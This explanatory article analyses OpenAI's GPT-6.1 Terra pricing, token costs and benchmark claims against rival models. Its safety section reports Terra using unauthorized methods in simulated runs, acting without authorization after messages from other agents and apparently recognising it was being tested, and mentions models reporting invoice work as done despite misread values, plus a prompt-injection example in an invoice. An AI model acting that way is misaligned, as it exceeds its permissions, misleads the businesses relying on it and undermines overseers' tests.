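# OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra price cut and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026

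## The two models and how AI use is priced

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the AI model GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026. OpenAI recommends it for interpreting images, operating software on a screen and writing. Customers pay $1 per million units of text they send to the model and $5 per million it produces. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, costs $2 and $12. On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on the Intelligence Index, a composite test score from Artificial Analysis.

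OpenAI presents Terra as a large gain in ability for less money, while a less favorable view is that it is a middling model whose main attraction is its price. The trade publication PYMNTS treated the release as a move against Google and wrote that OpenAI had "answered" by halving its price, although Terra came out two days before Carbon. All of these interpretations rely on price comparisons, which are easy to misread because the published rate is only one part of what a customer pays.

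### Tokens, rates and bills

Language models process text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. Businesses that build on a model usually reach it through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers, and they pay by the token. Input is everything the customer sends, including instructions, documents and the earlier part of a conversation. Output is what the model generates, and it costs more than input, five times as much in each of OpenAI's GPT-6 tiers. The list price is the published standard API rate for input and output, in dollars per million tokens. GPT-6.1 Terra's list price is $1 for input and $5 for output, written as $1/$5.

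A third rate applies to cached input, which is material that the customer sends repeatedly. For example, a program that sorts complaints may attach the same ten pages of instructions to each one. The provider can keep those pages in processed form and charge much less when they arrive again. The programmer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.6 models, which gave a 90% discount on cached input and charged 1.25 times the normal input rate to store it. GPT-6.1 Terra's cached rate is $0.05, a discount of 95%. Since 20 October, customers have also had the option of paying 2.5 times the input rate to keep material stored for 12 hours, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company's dated record of changes for developers.

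In its rate card for large business customers, OpenAI gives the formula for a request, which in compact form is:

cost = (input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose a company uses GPT-6.1 Terra to read invoices. Each request contains the same 8,000 tokens of instructions, already in the cache, and 2,000 tokens of new invoice text, and the model writes a 1,000-token reply. The cached instructions cost $0.0004, the invoice $0.002 and the reply $0.005, for a total of $0.0074 per request, or $740 for 100,000 invoices. The reply makes up about two-thirds of that total, though it is only one-eleventh of the tokens. Storing the instructions in the cache adds a cent each time the company has to do it. Without the cache, the same work would cost $1,500.

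Output length therefore matters, and the customer can partly control it through reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists six levels for GPT-6.1 Terra: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Medium is the default, and OpenAI advises raising it only if the better result is worth the extra time and tokens. The rate per token is the same at every level, but if a higher setting took the reply in the invoice example from 1,000 tokens to 4,000, the cost of the request would triple to a little over two cents.

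Comparisons of list prices leave out surcharges and discounts. On OpenAI's rate card, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens generally doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by 50%, and a faster mode doubles both rates. By late November, OpenAI was also offering discounts on GPT-6.1 Terra to customers who could wait. Eligible background jobs were 30% below the standard rate with a two-hour window and 40% below it with an eight-hour window.

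They also leave out most individual users. GPT-6.1 Terra is available to paying subscribers in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office tasks and programming. Plans come with a usage allowance, and subscribers normally don't pay per token, so a cheaper model lets them do more tasks within the same allowance.

### OpenAI's four tiers

OpenAI sells its general-purpose models in four tiers, which from highest to lowest are Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. The number in a model's name marks its generation, and OpenAI does not update every tier at the same time. In late October 2026, the newest model in each tier was as follows:

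| Model | Released | What OpenAI recommends it for | List price | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | The most demanding reasoning, coding and professional work | $10/$50 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | Complex work, with performance near Astra's at a lower cost | $2/$10 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Visual reasoning, computer use and writing | $1/$5 | $0.05 |
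| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Focused tasks in high volume | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.01 |

The price gaps between the tiers are uneven. Terra costs half as much as Sol and a tenth as much as Astra, but ten times as much as Luna. It is a "mid-tier" model, the usual label for one that a company sells below its strongest models in price and ability, but its price is proportionally much closer to that of Sol, the next model up, than to that of Luna, the next one down.

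OpenAI's guide gives examples of work for Terra: matching product photographs to catalogue entries, comparing technical drawings, drafting and revising text, and acting on what appears on an application's screen. In the last of these, called "computer use", the model looks at a screen and operates the software by clicking and typing, much as a person would. Terra can also run with no reasoning effort, a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack.

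OpenAI never released a GPT-6 Terra, so the natural comparison for GPT-6.1 Terra is GPT-5.6 Terra, which is a full generation older. Terra was the middle of three sizes in the GPT-5.6 family, which came out on 9 July. OpenAI began the next generation with Astra, a new tier above the other three, and followed it on 22 September with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Its price list a few days later showed these three GPT-6 models and no Terra. The next Terra came out in October as version 6.1, a number Sol had reached a month earlier.

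Because of the delay, GPT-5.6 Terra lost its price advantage over GPT-6 Sol, a newer model from a higher tier, a month before Terra's successor arrived. From 22 September, developers could buy Sol at $2/$10, while GPT-5.6 Terra still cost $2/$12. This makes October's halving somewhat less dramatic, because OpenAI had already undercut the old Terra price with Sol.

### What happened to GPT-5.6 Terra

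On 26 October, OpenAI put a new model on sale for less than the old one. It did not lower the price of any existing model, so "price cut" is a loose name for the event.

OpenAI had cut the price of an existing model in the summer. GPT-5.6 Terra started at $2.50/$15, and on 30 July, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI lowered its price by 20% and Luna's by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* set out the new rates and the company's reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI credited efficiency improvements in the systems that serve the models. Axios also pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese models with openly available weights. Existing GPT-5.6 Terra users got the lower rate at once, without changing their software.

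OpenAI did not reprice or retire GPT-5.6 Terra in October. Its changelog shows no further price change for the model up to 5 November, and the rate card from the end of October, which already includes the new Terra, still lists the old one at $2/$12. GPT-5.6 Terra was not on OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns in mid-November, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent tracker of software lifetimes, still listed it as active on 26 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns force a faster schedule, so GPT-5.6 Terra should remain available until late May 2027 at the earliest.

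Customers who did nothing on 26 October therefore kept paying the old rate. To get the new one, they had to switch models, which takes some work. OpenAI advises developers to test both Terras on representative images and workflows, at the same reasoning effort, before they move. Developers of applications in which the model calls outside tools through Chat Completions, an older way of sending requests, must also move those requests to the newer Responses API. The halved rate probably justifies this work for a business with a large volume of traffic, but it may not for a small one that is happy with its results.

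Terra's new price looks likely to last. OpenAI describes $1/$5 as the standard price and has set no end date for it. The $4/$20 price for GPT-5.6 Sol, in effect since 21 August, is a promotion that OpenAI first guaranteed until 21 November and later extended to the end of that month.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* puts the new model's prices 50% below those of both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The input, cached input and output prices are all exactly half of Sol's. Compared with GPT-5.6 Terra, the input price fell by exactly 50% and the cached input and output prices fell further, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026) pointed out the next day.

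### The Intelligence Index and cost per task

Coverage of both Terra and Carbon often judges what their prices buy by a measure from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs AI models through a common set of tests and publishes their scores, prices and speeds. The firm is separate from the laboratories whose models it ranks, but it has outside investors, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses his investment.

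The firm's headline figure is the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version as a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). One test, AA-Briefcase, gives the model simulated weeks-long office projects with thousands of source files. Another, AA-Omniscience, checks what the model knows and how often it makes up an answer.

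Version 5 of the index appeared on 27 October, the day after Terra and the day before Carbon. It uses a different set of tests from version 4, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. The tests are mainly English text. Some include images, but Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning separately, and visual reasoning is among the first uses OpenAI recommends for Terra. A model could therefore become much better at reading technical drawings and gain little on the index.

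Artificial Analysis also calculates the cost per task, the average dollar cost of running a model on one task of the index. Unlike the list price, this figure accounts for how many tokens the model uses. If a new model costs half as much per token but needs twice as many, the customer saves nothing.

GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, showed how far list price and cost per task can diverge. Its list price was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used version 4 of the index, gave both models a score of 61. At maximum effort, Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens, but a task cost 75% more. (At 2.5 times the price, 10% fewer output tokens would cost 2.25 times as much, so input costs presumably fell.) On the firm's separate index for coding agents, Astra used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, scored two points higher, and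 cost roughly the same per task.

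## OpenAI's case: better computer use at half the price

OpenAI's case for GPT-6.1 Terra centers on high-volume office work. Many businesses have thousands of small tasks in which someone reads a document or screen and then acts on it in another program. A model can take these over only if it makes few mistakes and costs little per task. For example, OpenAI considers Terra's price low enough to make it practical for the model to read incoming invoices and enter their details into accounting software. Its other examples include drafting proposals, filling out forms and editing videos.

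Pogorelec (2026) reported in *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* that subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans had access from the first day.

### How a model operates a computer

Computer use works as a loop. A program sends the model a screenshot and the task. The model identifies what is on the screen and returns an action, such as a click at a certain point or a few keystrokes. The program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, repeating this until the model signals that the task is finished. To enter a single invoice, the model may have to open a form, click on the supplier field, type a name, choose from a list, and repeat much of this for every line.

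Each screenshot counts as input tokens. The model retains nothing between requests, so the program usually resends the earlier screenshots and actions at every step. Each request is therefore longer than the last, and a task with twice as many steps needs roughly four times as much input.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each screenshot is 1,800 tokens and the model writes 200 tokens per step. The screenshots total 90,000 tokens and the output 10,000. But at each step the program also resends all the earlier screenshots and output, which adds up to 2.45 million repeated tokens. The table gives the cost of this task on the new and old Terra, assuming that all the repeated tokens come from the cache and that the customer pays 1.25 times the input rate to store each new screenshot.

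| Part of the bill | Tokens | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated screenshots and actions | 2,450,000 | 12.25¢ | 49.00¢ |
| New screenshots | 90,000 | 11.25¢ | 22.50¢ |
| Output | 10,000 | 5.00¢ | 12.00¢ |
| Total | 2,550,000 | 28.50¢ | 83.50¢ |

Without the cache, the task would cost $2.59 on the new model. Even with the cache, it costs nearly 40 times as much as the earlier $0.0074 request, in which the model only read an invoice and wrote a reply. Output made up about two-thirds of the cost of that request but makes up less than a fifth of the cost of this task.

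Longer tasks can also incur OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts, which begins when a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens per step, that happens after about 136 steps. TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, notes that the surcharge applies to the whole request, including the cached part. Terra accepts prompts of up to 1.05 million tokens, but developers can avoid the surcharge by dropping old screenshots before the prompt passes 272,000.

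The loop can also be slow. In September, OpenAI published simulated timings for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. OpenAI says Terra completes computer-use tasks more than three times as fast as either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which may matter as much to some customers as the price.

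Some office work doesn't need the loop. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) compared two ways of doing 52 Excel, Word and PowerPoint tasks. Models either worked in the web versions using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, or used code tools instead of the browser. The top models scored two to three points higher with code, at a half to a third of the cost. Clicking through screens therefore makes most sense for software that a program can't easily control any other way, which includes some accounting systems but not all.

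### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's main evidence on computer use comes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. One task is to build a 3D model from architectural drawings, and another is to log the shots in an animated film, with time codes, for its restorers. GPT-6.1 Terra, set to medium effort, beat GPT-5.6 Terra by 15 percentage points at about a third of the cost.

The lower prices could account for all of that saving. Between the two models, the price of input fell by 50%, output by 58% and cached input by 75%. If the new Terra used as many tokens of each kind as the old one, its bill would be between a quarter and a half of the old one, and in the 50-step example it is 34%. So the result is no evidence that the new model uses fewer tokens. The customer still saves the money and also gets the 15-point improvement.

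OpenAI also reported that Terra performed on par with GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark at a tenth of the price per token. The difference in cost per task could be larger or smaller.

Independent testing partly supports the claim about ability. In the Artificial Analysis test that allowed only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% at maximum effort. This shows that Terra can operate ordinary office software reliably, but the tasks were too easy to separate the best models, so the tie does not show that Terra equals Astra on harder work. By December this ability was no longer rare. GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also lost no points through their actions in the browser.

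The remaining mistakes matter for OpenAI's invoice example. Artificial Analysis found that models lost points mostly by misreading values on the screen, and that they usually reported the work as done anyway. A business that uses Terra for its accounts would still need a way to catch wrong amounts, because the model probably won't flag them.

OpenAI also reported a large improvement in coding, although that is not Terra's main purpose. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests how well agents solve problems by typing text commands at the command line, such as fixing a webpage whose layout shifts as it loads. GPT-6.1 Terra solved 50.3% of the tasks at maximum effort, compared with a published score of 21.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI conceded that Sol and Astra are still better suited to the hardest programming work.

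However, Pogorelec reported that Terra, at maximum effort, beat Sol at a lower cost on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests how well agents program for scientific research. One job is to follow dividing cells through time-lapse footage. On the same test, Terra came within five points of Opus 5.5, at less than a fifth of the estimated cost.

The improvement in factual accuracy may be the most useful of OpenAI's results for everyday work. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Terra on an internal set of prompts that tend to induce errors. At low effort, the old model made errors on 53.6% of them and the new one on 16.7%. At maximum effort, the rate fell by 18 points, from about 22% to 4.3%. The new model was thus more accurate at low effort than the old one at maximum effort, so customers might get better answers while paying for much less reasoning. These rates are a poor guide to how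 often the model is wrong in normal use, where prompts are less likely to induce errors, and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

OpenAI both chose the comparisons and reported the results. It compared Terra with its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam at medium effort, and with Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Both choices are defensible, since medium is the default and maximum effort shows the most a model can do. But a customer who runs Terra at medium effort cannot assume that the cost comparison with Opus still holds.

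### The ninefold cost claim

According to OpenAI, at maximum effort on Agents' Last Exam, Terra is over three times as token-efficient as Opus 5.5 and costs a fourth as much per token, "resulting in a ~9x lower cost per task". Pogorelec repeated that the two advantages work out to roughly nine, but simply multiplying them would make the task more than twelve times cheaper.

The threefold saving most likely applies mainly to output. A model that reasons more briefly writes fewer tokens, but it may still need to process about as many screens. In that case Terra's output would cost a twelfth as much as Opus's, and its input a fourth as much.

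For example, if a task costs $1.80 on Opus, with $1.50 for output and $0.30 for input, Terra's output would cost $0.125 and its input $0.075. The total would be $0.20, a ninth of the Opus price. OpenAI's figure is therefore plausible if input makes up about a sixth of the Opus bill. Actual bills are more complicated because cached input has its own rate, and the two companies may discount it differently.

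OpenAI's surcharge on long prompts could have a similar effect, since it raises Terra's output rate from $5 to $7.50. If Opus had no matching surcharge, its output rate would be about 2.7 times Terra's instead of four times. Terra's output would then cost an eighth as much as Opus's if it used a third as many tokens. Even a few long tasks could reduce the overall saving, because they account for a large share of total spending.

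OpenAI's figure is lower than the one its two stated advantages imply, so the gap doesn't suggest that OpenAI exaggerated. The company probably calculated the cost of each task from the actual mix of tokens and then explained the result loosely.

A more practical problem is that the saving varies with the task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Terra's estimated cost was less than a fifth of Opus's. If Terra's lower price per token alone makes it four times cheaper, a fivefold saving implies that it used only modestly fewer tokens. A company that switches from Opus to Terra can expect to save a good deal, but the ninefold figure comes from one benchmark at one effort setting.

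### The "Critical" cybersecurity rating

Pogorelec reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for abilities that could cause severe harm. The framework has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical, and Terra's rating is higher than its place in the product line might suggest.

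A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at this level. OpenAI gave Astra the rating on 1 September, and less than two months later it was selling a Critical-level model at a tenth of Astra's price.

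The rating concerns what a model can do, and OpenAI sells such models with protections against misuse. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. With Astra, OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later. Terra keeps the protections built for Astra, according to Pogorelec. OpenAI published Terra's safety results in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

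For a company that wants to automate its invoices, the more relevant risk is that the model does something without permission. A computer-use model can press any button on the screen, and text on that screen may contain instructions from a stranger. An invoice could include an instruction to change the supplier's bank details, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI reported that Terra resisted such attacks well in tests, and that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within the task and to be honest about its limitations and anything that blocked its work.

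Other results were less reassuring. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, reported that Terra violated restrictions in nearly 30% of simulated runs, using unauthorized methods to complete its task. It took unauthorized actions in 13.75% of cases after coming across messages from other AI agents. OpenAI's researchers also found evidence that the model understood it was being tested, which makes the tests a less certain guide to how it behaves at work.

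Wheatley concluded that Terra's more advanced abilities seem to come "at a slight cost in terms of safety". These two rates don't establish that, because they come without figures for GPT-5.6 Terra to compare them with, and OpenAI's own comparison suggests that the older model strayed from its task more often. The rates also come from simulations, so they don't estimate how often Terra would break a rule in an accounts department. But a model can improve on its predecessor and still fail often, so a business would be wise to limit what Terra can reach and to require a person's approval for payments.

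### Early coverage

Some technology outlets largely accepted OpenAI's case. In Android Authority's *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang*, Schenck (2026) wrote that Terra came close to Sol in many tests and was almost always cheaper. Schenck also cited the lower error rates and an OpenAI chart in which Terra sometimes edged past Astra. Schenck treats Terra's halved API price as halving the cost of running the model, which is true only if Terra and Sol use similar numbers of tokens, and doesn't mention OpenAI's advice to choose Sol or Astra for the hardest coding.

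Wheatley's article for SiliconANGLE was also favorable, except for its passage on safety. It presents Terra as a model for routine work that doesn't need Sol's power. That description is more modest than Schenck's and closer to how OpenAI divides its range. Wheatley and Schenck both published within hours of the launch and relied on OpenAI's results, without running their own tests.

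## The view that Terra is a middling model sold on price

Decrypt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency and AI, called Terra a "Half-Good AI Model at Half the Price" in a headline on launch day. Google announced Carbon two days later, so the headline can't refer to it. GPT-6.1 Terra does cost half as much as either GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The meaning of "half-good" is less clear, and the phrase may be little more than wordplay, but many users were also unimpressed.

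The case against Terra is that a lower price doesn't help people who need a better model than the existing ones. By October, many programmers considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the best model for their work and were waiting for OpenAI to beat it. OpenAI instead released Terra, which was weaker on most tasks than the company's own Sol.

### Terra's score on launch day

Independent test results gave this view some support. On 27 October, the Chinese technology site TMTPost published *GPT-6.1 Terra发布，评论区：拉完了* (2026), an article about hostile comments under OpenAI's announcement. It reported that Terra scored 48 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort, six points more than GPT-5.6 Terra but below both Sol and Opus 5.5.

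Those scores come from version 4.3.2 of the index, which Artificial Analysis replaced the day after Terra's launch. Le Recul's *GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol ou Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), a French comparison based on published data, gives the version 5 scores as of 30 October. It also includes Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-tier model.

| Model | Index 4.3.2 | Index 5 | List price |
|---|---|---|---|
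| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | – | $2/$12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48 | 51 | $1/$5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 | $2/$10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 54 | $2/$10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | $4/$20 |

(The 61 that Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6 Sol in September presumably comes from an earlier release of version 4 with different tests. Otherwise, the older Sol would be nine points ahead of the newer one.)

Terra's score of 48 is 92% of Sol's 52, but that ratio depends on which tasks are in the test, so it doesn't show that Terra is 92% as good. Suppose the index were an exam with 100 tasks, of which Terra solves 48 and Sol 52. With the same two models, adding 100 easy tasks that both solve would raise the scores to 148 and 152 out of 200, a ratio of 97%. Removing 40 of the original tasks that both solved would instead leave Terra with 8 out of 60 and Sol with 12, a ratio of 67%.

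The move to version 5 had a similar effect. Terra's score rose from 83% to 88% of Opus's within days, though Terra had not improved and Opus had not gotten worse.

"Half" has no clear meaning on such a scale for the same reason. Half of Sol's score would be 26, far below even the old Terra's 42, but a score of 26 would not mean that a model was half as useful as Sol. The model might do simple jobs just as well as Sol and be useless for hard ones.

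Terra's position between two other models depends somewhat less on which tasks the index includes. The new Terra gained six of the ten points that separated GPT-5.6 Terra from Sol, or 60% of the gap. Adding tasks that all three models solve, or that all three fail, would not change this fraction, though adding tasks that suit one of the models could. On the launch-day index, the most sensible reading of "half-good" is therefore that Terra is a little over halfway from its predecessor to Sol, which is respectable for a model that costs half as much as either.

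### What users objected to

TMTPost was less generous, judging Terra to be middling in both price and ability. It acknowledged that the model was better and much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Terra, but thought that anyone hoping for OpenAI's next top model would be disappointed.

Many of the comments it collected express that disappointment. One user wanted a model stronger than Opus 5.5 and said nobody cared whether Terra was faster or cheaper. Another asked why anyone would choose Terra over Opus, and a user on Reddit's forum for Codex users called the launch an advertisement for Claude. Some users also wondered why OpenAI had published so few benchmarks, when it used to provide a full table.

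These comments are weak evidence about Terra. People who post about a model within hours of its release have rarely used it much, and TMTPost chose comments to illustrate a backlash. Many of the critics also seem to be programmers, and OpenAI recommends Sol or Astra for their hardest work. Sol itself was six points behind Opus on the launch-day index, so the complaint applies at least as much to OpenAI's whole range as to Terra.

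The view was fair as a complaint about OpenAI's range. Users who wanted a stronger model than Terra got one within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new Sol in November. LeMagIT's *GPT-6.2 Astra et Sol* (2026) judged that OpenAI was again level with its competitors on paper, which implies that it had been behind when Terra came out.

Ted Sanders, an OpenAI researcher, responded to some of the criticism on the discussion site Hacker News. According to TMTPost, Sanders said that Terra was faster than Sol and Astra, might be better at technical communication, and was close to them in visual understanding and computer use, but was slightly worse at most other things. Sanders also conceded that it was not a major release for subscribers. This account is more modest than OpenAI's announcement and fits the index scores well.

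### Claims about writing, personality and speed

TMTPost's most specific criticism is that OpenAI did not publish a dedicated test of Terra's writing, personality or subtle understanding of what users want. Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI called Terra the company's first model to make significant progress in all three, and OpenAI's announcement also promises clearer, more natural writing.

That omission doesn't show the claim is false. Good writing is partly a matter of taste, and a benchmark with fixed answers can't measure it well. But OpenAI could have shown readers unlabeled pairs of texts from the old and new Terra and reported how often they preferred the new one. OpenAI recommends Terra for three uses, which include writing but not coding, so it is odd that the company provided numbers for coding but none for writing.

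Most ChatGPT users couldn't easily check for themselves, either. TMTPost noted that Terra was not available at launch in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where personality probably matters most.

One user who tried Terra said it was worse than Sol at operating a computer and not as fast as advertised. The first complaint is hard to assess without knowing the tasks. In OpenAI's own results on Agents' Last Exam, Terra scored 1.4 points higher than Sol at maximum effort, but that lead is too small to be meaningful. Le Recul quotes Sanders as saying that the margins of error on OpenAI's charts are commonly around ±5%, so the two models could be equally good at this work, or either could be slightly better.

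The complaint about speed is better supported. OpenAI says Terra finishes computer-use tasks more than three times as fast as Sol. On the Intelligence Index, which consists mostly of other kinds of tasks, Le Recul found that Terra averaged 655 seconds per task and Sol 861. That is 24% less time, a real improvement but one that a user might not notice. Plotly, which makes data analysis software, also found Terra the fastest of the models it tested on 43 unpublished questions about a set of wind turbine data. Terra therefore seems to be faster than Sol in general, though the threefold advantage may be limited to computer use.

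### Too many models to choose from

Another common objection was that Terra has no obvious place in OpenAI's range. One user quoted by TMTPost argued that Luna, at a tenth of the price, makes more sense for anyone who wants the lowest cost, and Sol for anyone who needs a better model. Other users could no longer tell whether to use Terra, Sol or Astra, because OpenAI updates the tiers at different times and a lower tier sometimes beats a higher one.

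Business analysts had a similar reaction. *OpenAI casse les prix de GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), from the French IT magazine LeMagIT, describes Terra's ratio of price to performance as very favorable on paper. But it reports that analysts found the number of available models somewhat confusing and thought the benchmarks poorly reflected how businesses use AI.

Because of this confusion, a company that wants to choose well has to test several models at several levels of reasoning effort, and test again when OpenAI updates a tier. In Le Recul's comparison, the ranking changed with the effort level. At medium effort, Terra matched or beat Sonnet 5.5 on OpenAI's charts at a lower cost, while Sol beat both for a moderate extra charge. At maximum effort, Sonnet had the best score on every chart that included it, but could cost ten times as much per task as the two OpenAI models.

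Terra's price advantage over Sol can also nearly disappear. At maximum effort on MMMU-Pro, a test of visual reasoning, Terra scored 85.5% and Sol 86.3%, and Terra cost only about 8% less per question. Visual reasoning is supposed to be one of Terra's specialties. If Sol offers the same quality for almost the same money and is better at most other tasks, using Sol for everything would be simpler.

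The analysts' point about benchmarks is harder to use against Terra. Benchmarks typically have fixed tasks and clear marking criteria, while a business has its own documents, outdated software and unwritten rules, and often no agreed definition of a good result. This difference is a reason to doubt OpenAI's figures, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a score of 48 makes Terra a mediocre choice for an accounts department.

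### Judging a mid-tier model on routine work

Terra's defenders say its critics judge it by the wrong standard. A company with thousands of invoices to process needs a model that handles them reliably and cheaply, and gains nothing from one that can also solve hard programming problems. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr) took this view in *GPT-6.1 Terra骨折价发布，Agent时代的打工模型来了* (2026), whose title describes Terra as a worker for the age of AI agents. It argued that continuing to make stronger AI at lower prices will matter as much as releasing the next most powerful model.

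Analysts at the research firm Gartner had given businesses similar advice before Terra existed. In June, Computer Weekly's *Gartner warns AI model advantage is shrinking* (2026) reported their view that the leading models' abilities were converging. They urged IT managers to improve their data quality, their staff's understanding of AI and the way AI fits into their processes, instead of chasing the latest models. This supports choosing a model that is good enough, but it also suggests that a business with a working system shouldn't rush to replace it with Terra.

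The reply is sound as far as it goes, but whether Terra saves money also depends on what its mistakes cost. The 50-step computer task in the earlier example cost 28.5 cents on Terra, and the same number of tokens would cost 57 cents at Sol's rates. If the task is to enter an invoice, and an employee spends $2 worth of time correcting each wrong entry, Terra is the better buy as long as it gets no more than 14 extra invoices wrong per hundred compared with Sol. If nobody notices the wrong entries and each one costs the company $50, one extra mistake in 175 invoices cancels the saving.

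The margin is even thinner for small tasks. When the model only reads an invoice and writes a reply, Terra costs 0.74 cents per invoice, half as much as Sol. If each correction costs $2, one extra mistake in 270 invoices would cancel the saving. For work like this, a small difference in accuracy can easily matter more than a halved price, though the user who said that nobody cares about a cheaper model was exaggerating.

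The browser-based office work on which Terra tied with Astra can't reveal such a difference. More useful tests would include invoices with unfamiliar layouts or poor scans, product photographs that match several similar catalogue entries, and forms in old software with badly labeled fields. A company could run Luna, Terra and Sol on past cases with known answers, at the same effort setting, and count both the mistakes and how many of them the model reported. If Luna does well enough, paying for Terra is a waste of money. A few hundred cases would be enough to detect a gap of 14 mistakes per hundred, but detecting a gap of one in 175 would take thousands.

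Programmers can run small checks of the same kind. *GPT-6.1 Terra Draws a Python Reading a Book*, from the Python teaching site Real Python, uses short tasks to test whether the model uses modern syntax, knows about recent releases, makes a focused edit and copes with made-up functions. A programmer is likely to meet all of these in an ordinary week, and a model that handles them well could be worth buying even if it never catches up with Opus.

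## How much cheaper Terra is per token and per task

OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much per token as both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, though its prices for cached input and output are less than half those of GPT-5.6 Terra. Savings per task are harder to predict because the new Terra can use more tokens than the model it replaces. At maximum effort, the measured savings over Sol range from 8% on visual reasoning questions to 44%.

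### The reduction for each kind of token

OpenAI charges for cache writes as well as for new input, cached input and output. A cache write stores material so that later requests can reuse it at the cached rate. OpenAI's *Pricing* page gives the cache-write rate for the old Terra, and EconoTimes gives the rate for the new one.

| Rate per million tokens | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Reduction | GPT-6.1 Sol |
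|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.00 | $1.00 | 50% | $2.00 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.05 | 75% | $0.10 |
| Cache writes | $2.50 | $1.25 | 50% | $2.50 |
| Output | $12.00 | $5.00 | 58% | $10.00 |

The reductions differ, so the saving over the old Terra depends on the work. It is little more than 50% for a job that mostly reads new documents and larger for an agent that resends a long history at every step, as in the earlier 50-step computer task.

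The cut is larger when measured from the price before July. GPT-5.6 Terra cost $2.50/$15 until the July reduction that Axios reported, and the new price is 60% lower than that for input and 67% lower for output. OpenAI instead advertised the cut from the more recent price, which is the fairer comparison.

The new rates also make caching worthwhile after one or two reuses. Storing a million tokens for 30 minutes and reusing them once costs $1.30, while sending them twice without the cache costs $2. Storing them for 12 hours costs $2.50, so the customer has to reuse them twice to save money. The 12-hour option suits a company whose invoices arrive an hour apart, since a 30-minute cache would expire between them.

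### Long prompts, batch jobs and fast mode

Few large customers pay the standard rates for everything. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for batch jobs, where the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later, and for "flex" processing, a slower service for work that isn't urgent. *GPT-6.1 Terra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), by MapleHill Labs, a company that tracks model prices, lists the resulting rates for Terra. The table gives the rates for input, cached input and output, in that order.

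| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2 / $0.20 / $12 | $1 / $0.05 / $5 |
| Batch or flex | $1 / $0.10 / $6 | $0.50 / $0.025 / $2.50 |
| Fast mode | $4 / $0.40 / $24 | $2 / $0.10 / $10 |
| Prompt over 272,000 tokens | $4 / $0.40 / $18 | $2 / $0.10 / $7.50 |

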